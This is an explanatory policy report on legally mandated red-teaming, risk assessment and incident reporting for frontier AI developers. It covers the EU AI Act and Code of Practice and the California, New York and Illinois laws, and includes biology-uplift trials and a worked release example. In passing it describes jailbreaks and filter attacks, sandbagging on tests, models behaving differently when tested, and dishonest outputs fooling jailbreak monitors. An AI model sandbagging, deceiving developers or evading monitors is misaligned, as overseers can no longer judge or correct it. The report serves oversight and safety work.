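# Mandatory red-teaming, risk assessment and incident response for AI developers: what they cost and what accountability they bring

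## Which laws require these practices, and of whom

Companies that build large AI models commonly test them for dangerous behaviour before release, write down the risks they find, and keep plans for responding when something goes wrong. Until 2025 they did most of this by choice or because they had promised to. Since then, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written these practices into law. The three state laws closely resemble one another. The European law requires different things of developers, which affects both their costs and what outsiders can hold them to.

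### Five terms

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to get past a model's safeguards or make it cause harm, so that its developer can find weaknesses before someone else does. For example, a tester might pose as a chemistry teacher and try, over a long conversation, to coax a chatbot into giving instructions for a nerve agent. Legal texts usually call this "adversarial testing". It is one kind of model evaluation, which is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.

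In a risk assessment, the developer lists the harms a model might contribute to, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. A teacher planning a class trip to a river does this informally when she considers that a child could fall in, notes that the water is shallow in June and that two adults will stand on the bank, and decides that the class can go. Red-teaming supplies some of the evidence, but someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

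Incident response means preparing for failures, dealing with them and reporting them. After a failure, an AI developer might cut off access to a model, investigate what happened and notify a public authority.

Compliance cost is what a firm spends because of a legal duty, beyond what it would have spent anyway. For a restaurant, the temperature log it keeps for the inspector counts, but the refrigerator doesn't, because the restaurant would own one anyway. The distinction matters here because the largest AI developers were already doing much of what the new laws require.

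Accountability is a developer's obligation to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A regulator that can read a developer's records but cannot fine it or shut down its operations provides only part of that accountability.

### From promises to statutes

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the compute thresholds in later state bills to the order. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to write and publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for assessing and limiting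 severe risks. CSIS counts 20 signatories.

California's first attempt at a statute, Senate Bill 1047, went much further than the pledge. It would have placed duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025. According to CSIS, the report recommended transparency as the way to learn more about the risks.

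Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then introduced a narrower one, SB 53, and legislators narrowed it again before it passed. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

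New York's law was similarly scaled back, mostly after the legislature had voted. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that SB 53 contains no such ban. RAISE's penalties were also far higher than SB 53's, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

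Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 while objecting that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act into line with California's. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and the eight-figure fines.

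Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the act was part of an effort to build a national standard out of state laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) found that legislators had largely copied the other two states' laws but added one significant new requirement, a duty to hire independent auditors.

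The European Union has its own version of these requirements in its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024. The duties on developers of the most advanced models began a year later.

In CSIS's reading, the heaviest US proposals failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and said a mandate was needed because not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. These practices remain voluntary at the federal level. The Trump administration opposes such state laws, and its executive order of June 2026 only invites companies to give the government early access to their models.

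### Which developers the laws cover

All three state laws apply to a "frontier developer", a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

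A smaller frontier developer has only a few obligations. It must publish a basic report with each new model (with details such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions), report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers in California and Illinois, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. A well-funded startup with a very large model and little revenue therefore has duties under SB 53 but faces no civil fine for breaching them.

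The AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. Regulators can also designate smaller models. The developer's revenue is not a criterion. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold, all now well behind the frontier.

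The laws also cover different harms. The states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere.

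*Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act relies on a much looser concept, systemic risk, whose definition includes negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". This could include large-scale manipulation of voters. The state laws would cover the same conduct only if it killed or injured people or caused a billion dollars in damage, and did so in one of the three listed ways.

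### What each law demands

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Presumed above 10^25 training operations; no revenue test | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Red-teaming** | Mandated outright | Not named; large developers describe and follow their own methods | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California |
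| **Risk assessment** | Mandated outright | Large developers describe their own method, follow it and publish summaries | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California, with a yearly independent audit |
| **Incident response** | Tracking and reporting mandated | Reporting mandated; large developers describe their response plan | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Supervising body** | AI Office of the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues |
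| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Start dates** | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

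Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A developer that skips red-teaming breaks the law, even if it explains why. The recitals, which guide how courts and regulators read the Act, add that the evaluations should happen in particular before a developer first places the model on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, a law firm's reprint of the passage. The article, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, and to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

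SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the mitigations that apply beyond them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the response to critical safety incidents. The law never uses the words "red-teaming" or "adversarial testing". According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Gluck likewise concluded that neither California's law nor New York's original bill prescribes specific tests.

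A large developer that assessed nothing would struggle to comply, because its framework must cover assessment and it must carry out what the framework contains, so "whether" probably goes a little too far. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. But the law lets the developer decide what an assessment involves. One company could promise months of red-teaming by outside specialists and another a short set of automated questions, and both would comply if they did what they promised.

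Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework and the state enforces it. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its framework or for making a materially misleading statement about following it. The developer may change the framework without official approval, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company that decided to stop red-teaming altogether would therefore have to say so publicly and give reasons, whereas in Europe it would be breaking the law.

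How much this matters depends on what developers would do without any law. Those that already red-team heavily will continue to do so in both Europe and the United States, and for them the state laws mainly add a duty to publish and legal exposure. The difference between European and state law would matter more if commercial pressure made a developer want to test less.

New York's text closely follows California's, with a few changes that give the regulator more information and power. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California's law uses the word "approaches". The new office may write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and pay a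 proportional share of the office's running costs. Operating without a current statement costs $1,000 a day. The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's wording on the framework and borrows New York's disclosure statement and scale of penalties. From 2028, it also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other two states does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together form a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states anyway. That seems right for the requirements the laws share. Where they differ, a company active in all three states will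 in effect have to meet the strictest version of each rule, which means New York's level of detail and, from 2028, the Illinois audit.

Reporting is the only practice that all four laws mandate outright, with deadlines ranging from hours to weeks. The state laws require it only for "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

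The EU allows much larger fines than California. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. In California, the same company faces at most $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of its revenue, though fines for several violations would add up.

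### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and gives engineers little detail on what phrases such as "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" require, so the Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose models broadly, while its safety and security chapter covers only systemic-risk models. A developer that signs up to the safety chapter commits to a much more specific routine. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the main steps are a safety framework before release, evaluations that include adversarial testing, a decision on whether each risk is acceptable, and a model report to the AI Office.

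Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, developers that meet a European harmonised standard, a technical specification that official standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would take adherence as proof of compliance. CSET says the Code carries the same presumption, but the Act only lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists. A developer that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

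In practice, signatories can follow the Code instead of inventing and defending their own methods. As CSET points out, the Code also gives companies that don't sign a fair idea of what the Commission will expect. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code as adequate in August 2025.

The Commission's list of signatories from that month includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to the practices discussed here. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as CSET reported. Article 55 still binds Meta, so it must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

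### Neighbouring rules

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk systems", a separate category defined by how a system is used. Examples include software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in machinery. Providers of these systems must run a risk-management process, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus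 for AI approved*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. China's rules for generative AI, as Brookings describes them, focus instead on mandatory registration of algorithms, mandatory content moderation, and security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion.

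## How mandatory red-teaming works

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to evaluate their models, including by red-teaming, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It doesn't specify how many testers to use, how long to test or what counts as a pass. Most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice. The Code lists red-teaming as one of several acceptable methods, alongside question sets, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. Developers that sign the Code must still red-team their models, because the Act requires it.

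Signatories to the Code must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. During development they run lighter checks, often automated, at points they have chosen in advance. After release, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the signatory will release a more capable one in less than a month. Red-teaming is therefore a recurring expense, although signatories can reuse earlier results that still hold.

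### Choosing the harm and the testers

The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The signatory adds any other risks it identifies and writes scenarios for each. One scenario might involve an undergraduate working alone, and another a well-funded team of professionals. A model that adds nothing to the professionals' abilities could still help the undergraduate a lot, so the scenario determines what the test has to measure.

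State law leaves this step largely to the developer, which describes how it sets and assesses its own danger thresholds.

Testers need to understand both AI models and the harm in question. Someone good at tricking chatbots may not be able to tell whether the virology in an answer is correct. The Code therefore suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Testers should also have suitably deep access to the model, which can include its written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They also need enough time. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a signatory could defend a shorter test.

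The signatory must also bring in independent external evaluators. The Code goes further here than the Act, whose recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and sound information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

Under one of the two exceptions, a signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most trivially higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship almost certainly wouldn't.

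A signatory can also go ahead without outside testers if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the lack of an outside test as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A signatory could abuse this exception because it decides who is qualified, although it has to justify the result to the AI Office.

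California requires much less. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer only to describe and report its use of outside assessors, so a developer whose framework promised no outside testing could lawfully report that there was none. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects to this. It quotes the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned, which found that "transparency alone is insufficient", and warns that without robust outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The worry seems fair for testing in particular, because an outsider who reads only a summary is unlikely to notice a badly designed test.

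### Legal protection for outside testers

A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will give weapons advice may well be breaking the company's terms of use, and the company could close the researcher's account or sue. Under the Code, signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models after release and publish what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully access users' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional.

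Signatories must give these evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train their models on the test data without the evaluators' express permission.

Each company selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, so a researcher who tests a model uninvited can't safely rely on the promised protection. The company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover employees, not outside testers.

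### Drawing out the model's ability and attacking its safeguards

Testers must find out what the model can do with its safeguards off and how well those safeguards hold up. The developer's report to the AI Office must compare the two.

A test can underestimate a model's ability if the model refuses a question or has too little time to work on it. Evaluators call the work of getting a model's best performance "elicitation". They may give the model more computing time, connect it to tools, improve the prompts or train it further. The Code requires signatories' elicitation to match at least the skill of the people in the misuse scenario and the conditions in which customers will use the model. If customers will be able to connect the model to a web browser and let it run code, a test in a chat window without those tools isn't enough. Signatories must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging",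 in which a model deliberately underperforms during a test.

Testers then turn the safeguards back on and try to defeat them. They might use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, or retrain the model so that it stops refusing. The more the release decision relies on a safeguard, the harder they must try to defeat it. If a developer concedes its model could explain a dangerous procedure but says a filter will block the answer, testers need to attack the filter very thoroughly. The filter matters less if the model can't explain the procedure at all.

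The state laws require a large developer to describe how it applies safeguards and how it reviews whether they are adequate before deployment, but they don't require anyone to test the safeguards by attacking them.

### Recording, fixing and reporting

The model report must contain all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, and explain how the testers ran and scored each evaluation and how they elicited the model's capabilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to show only its model's best refusals. The developer must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years after release.

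If the developer decides in its wider risk assessment that the risk is unacceptable, the Code requires it to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. State law has no such rule, but a developer whose framework promised to hold back a dangerous model would break the law by releasing it.

Repairs to AI systems are often less certain to work than repairs to ordinary software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small code change often fixes a conventional security flaw, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to defend image-recognition systems against images altered to fool them, with little progress. The paper recommends addressing such weaknesses as whole classes rather than one by one, and surrounding the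 model with several layers of defence. Repeating the original prompts in a retest therefore proves little, and testers need fresh attacks of the same kind.

The developer must give the AI Office the model report by the time of release, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The report must include any available findings from the outside evaluators, as confidentiality allows, or explain why there were none. The public may see much less, since signatories have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

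Under the state laws, by contrast, the main product is a public summary, due no later than the model's release. A large frontier developer can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same rules, and the Illinois General Assembly added that the summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". However, none of the three laws requires the summary to include the prompts, the scoring rules or sample answers, which limits what a computer can verify.

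### A worked example: can a model help a novice in the laboratory?

To find out whether its model would help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory biology, a developer needs a comparison group, because some novices would succeed with a search engine alone. It also needs a measure of success and a danger threshold, and should set both before seeing any results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI models and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers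 switched off. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, but with only nine successes in all, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in a novice's chances to more than a doubling. Other measures suggested a benefit. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, the group with models had the higher success rate. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the confidence interval for that estimate also included no effect.

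The trial wasn't a compliance test, but suppose a developer's framework had set the danger threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate. The central estimate falls well short of that, but the interval extends past it. A Code signatory must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and weak elicitation, so it couldn't declare the model safe on this result alone. It could bring in other evidence, treat the threshold as crossed and add safeguards, or run a bigger trial. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, more than three times as many as took part.

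In California, the developer would follow its own framework and publish a summary. It could accurately report that a randomised trial found no significant difference. A careful reader would also want to know the width of the confidence interval, but the statute doesn't specifically require the developer to report it.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the size of the trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology questions and computer-based tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts working without AI on four of the question sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

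Both studies used models of about the same generation, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between answering questions about laboratory work and doing it. The Zhang study has the clearer result, but the Hong trial is closer to the harm that regulators care about and had stricter random assignment. If a developer set its threshold at doubled performance, the model would cross it on the written tasks, but the laboratory result would be inconclusive. Under the Code, the developer would have to justify why the test it chose is a good guide to real-world behaviour. Neither result is strong evidence about the models on sale now, which are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

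### Where the testing falls short

Participants in both studies had trouble eliciting what the models could do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices left much of the models' ability unused. In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get accurate answers for a task that involved analysing genetic sequences. If the scenario concerns true novices, the test should capture their clumsiness. But a result from clumsy users can't rule out danger from skilled ones, and users improve with practice.

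Time is another constraint. The laboratory trial took 39 sessions over eight weeks, about twice the Code's example of 20 business days, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended. A company that releases a new model every few months can't easily run such a trial for each one. It will probably rely on quicker substitutes such as question sets, which in this case produced much more alarming results than the laboratory trial. In other cases, a quick test could just as easily miss a danger that takes weeks to appear.

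Models now distinguish tests from real use and adjust their behaviour, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an experiment in which models' dishonest answers fooled every jailbreak monitor that looked only at outputs. This is a serious problem for the whole red-teaming duty, because more testing of the same kind doesn't solve it. The Code directs signatories to minimise such deception but contains no method that reliably rules it out. Access to a model's written reasoning may help testers notice it.

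Even honest results are hard to compare. The usual summary of an attack on safeguards is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Suppose every attempt against a model has a 2% chance of success. A company that tries each attack once would report about 2%. A second company, testing the same model, might try each attack ten times and count it as successful if any attempt worked. If the attempts are independent, it would report about 18%. A regulator that saw only the two percentages might conclude that the second company had tested a model nine times as easy to break.

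Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) add in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that the rate can change between sessions, so an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. They suggest repeating the test many times to get a rough estimate. They also warn against comparing applications on this rate alone, since prompts suited to a banking chatbot reveal little about a different product. Repeating the test would reduce random variation, but companies would still need to agree on the prompts, the number of attempts and what counts as harm.

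Article 55 relies on "standardised protocols", which largely don't exist for red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on conventional cybersecurity red-teaming. The AI papers didn't report a pre-engagement stage, when a cybersecurity team would normally agree the scope and rules of the exercise. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend borrowing cybersecurity's formal procedures. This would make exercises easier to repeat, but it wouldn't determine how much biological help from a model is too much.

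Companies have so far published too little for outsiders to check their red-teaming results. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that when companies report that an external red team found no uplift above a threshold, they almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and two independent evaluations, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims, partly because Anthropic had redacted key sections. Some of that secrecy is justified, since publishing a full set of biological test questions could be dangerous. This is an argument for confidential review by a regulator, which the Code provides for, and it shows a weakness in laws that depend on public summaries.

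### What makes testing expensive

The main inputs are specialists, computing, human participants and contracts with outside evaluators. Neither the Code nor the state laws put a price on any of them. The Code requires only that computing, staffing and engineering budgets be "adequate".

If five specialists spent the Code's 20 business days on each of its four named risks, they would use 400 person-days, not counting outside evaluation or retesting. Computing costs rise with the length of each test, the number of repeat runs and the extra processing time needed for good elicitation. Developers must also pay engineers to check whether a model scored low because of a software bug or a refusal rather than a lack of ability.

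The cost of human trials varies widely. At full attendance, the laboratory study's 153 participants would have spent nearly 24,000 hours on it. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, their time alone would cost about $480,000, and the developer would still need materials, supervisors, people to judge the results and a laboratory with suitable safety controls. The 500-person version would take up to 78,000 hours, or about $1.6 million in wages. In the computer-based study, 47 of the novices typically did one task each, which at 13 hours apiece would come to at most about 600 hours. This cheaper design is tempting for a company under time pressure, but it leaves out the hands-on work that made the laboratory tasks so hard.

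Automation can reduce the cost of attacking safeguards. Srivastava and colleagues at the IT company Infosys describe manual red-teaming as slow, costly and hard to scale, and report a shift towards software that generates attacks and judges the responses. They also cite a study of 100 generative AI products, which concluded that automation widens coverage but human oversight is still essential. Software can try thousands of jailbreaks overnight, but it can't show whether an untrained person could carry out the instructions a model gives.

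Developers could also share the expense, and the Code encourages signatories to pool evaluation methods and infrastructure. But sharing a trial can make it harder to isolate each model's effect. In the laboratory trial, participants could switch freely among three companies' models, so no company can determine from the result how much its own model contributed. Using a separate group for each model would measure this, but would bring back much of the cost that sharing was meant to save.

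## How mandatory risk assessment works

After testing a model, the developer weighs the results with other evidence and decides whether to release it, and with which safeguards. The EU Code of Practice prescribes a sequence of steps for this decision. California's SB 53 lets the developer choose the steps but requires it to publish them.

### The Code's sequence

Under the European Commission's text, a developer that signs the Code must approve its safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model falls under the systemic-risk rules. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. Writing the framework early matters because a company that already knows its model's score may be tempted to set the danger threshold just above it. The two-week deadline is weak protection against this,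 since most testing of a new model will be over by then. The protection is stronger for later models because the framework already exists.

For each model, the developer lists what could go wrong, starting from the broad kinds of harm in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A risk counts as systemic only if it stems specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely through the products built on the model. The maker of a companion chatbot might add harm to public mental health. The list always includes the Code's four named risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation).

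The developer then analyses each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence such as past incidents, forecasts, expert interviews and the abilities of rival models. It maps how the harm could unfold and estimates its probability and severity. The developer may express the estimate as a range of percentages and euros, a grid or a single word such as "moderate", though a single word gives the AI Office much less to check than a range does.

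The developer judges the results against tiers, which are levels of capability that call for increasingly strong safeguards. For each of the four named risks, the framework must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the developer will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. The developer should therefore know which safeguards its next model would need before it starts building that model.

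When the developer compares the results with its tiers, it must add a safety margin to allow for capability gains after testing, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that users get around. The developer can go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must strengthen the safeguards and repeat the sequence.

Safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and opening access in stages. The developer must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model less capable than one that anyone can already download is exempt from this security requirement.

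The Code also covers who makes these judgements. A developer can comply by giving oversight to a board committee, making senior research or product managers responsible for the risks they create, and having a different executive monitor them. An internal audit function, or an equivalent, supports the person who reports to the board on whether the system works.

The developer uses all of this to write a model report, which it sends to the AI Office before release. The report must include the test results, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. If the developer plans a change to the model that would undermine the justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. At least once a year, it must also check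 whether the framework is still adequate and record any times it broke its own rules.

### California's three documents

SB 53 requires three types of document from a large frontier developer rather than an equivalent sequence: a safety framework, a transparency report for each new model and a regular summary of the catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can include the transparency report in a longer document, such as the system card many companies already publish with a new model.

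*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing. The requirement exists because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it. Employees may work for months with a version that has few safeguards, and the model might get round the company's controls. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the summaries particularly important because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

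Developers file the summaries confidentially through an online portal, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public, but the final law exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials with a specific need to know.

Brookings argues that annual framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create "a continuous feedback loop". The summaries contribute to that loop only if officials read them and respond. The statute requires the office to review incident reports but not these internal-use summaries.

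California may learn more than Europe about models that only a developer's employees use. Before releasing a model, a Code signatory can rely on lighter checks unless the results show that more are needed. New York's act also requires regular confidential reports on internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

### From a test result to a release

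Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model called Heron using 3 × 10^26 operations, so that both the AI Act and SB 53 apply. To assess the risk of cyberattacks, it counts how many of 50 simulated company networks the model can take over without human help when its safeguards are off. The developer's framework sets four tiers:

- **Tier 1 (below 10%):** train the model to refuse harmful requests.
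- **Tier 2 (10% to below 40%):** also filter out requests for help with an attack.
- **Tier 3 (40% to below 70%):** also show that fewer than 1% of red-teamers' attacks get past the filter, and offer an unfiltered version only to vetted security firms.
- **Tier 4 (70% or more):** don't release the model.

Heron takes control of 18 of the 50 networks, or 36%, which would put it in tier 2. But outside testers had scored the developer's previous model about 10 percentage points higher than the developer's own staff had. The developer therefore adds a 10-point margin and treats Heron's score as 46%, which puts it in tier 3.

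Red-teamers then attack the filter 1,000 times and get past it 30 times (3%). That rate is too high for tier 3, so the developer has to delay the release. It improves the filter and orders 1,000 new attacks, of which 3 succeed (0.3%). The developer now judges the risk acceptable and releases Heron with the filter on.

| Step | Heron | Record under the Code | Record under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
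| **Set tiers and safeguards** | Four tiers | Safety framework, sent to the AI Office | Safety framework, published |
| **Test the model** | 36% of networks | Model report, with methods and sample outputs | Summary in the transparency report |
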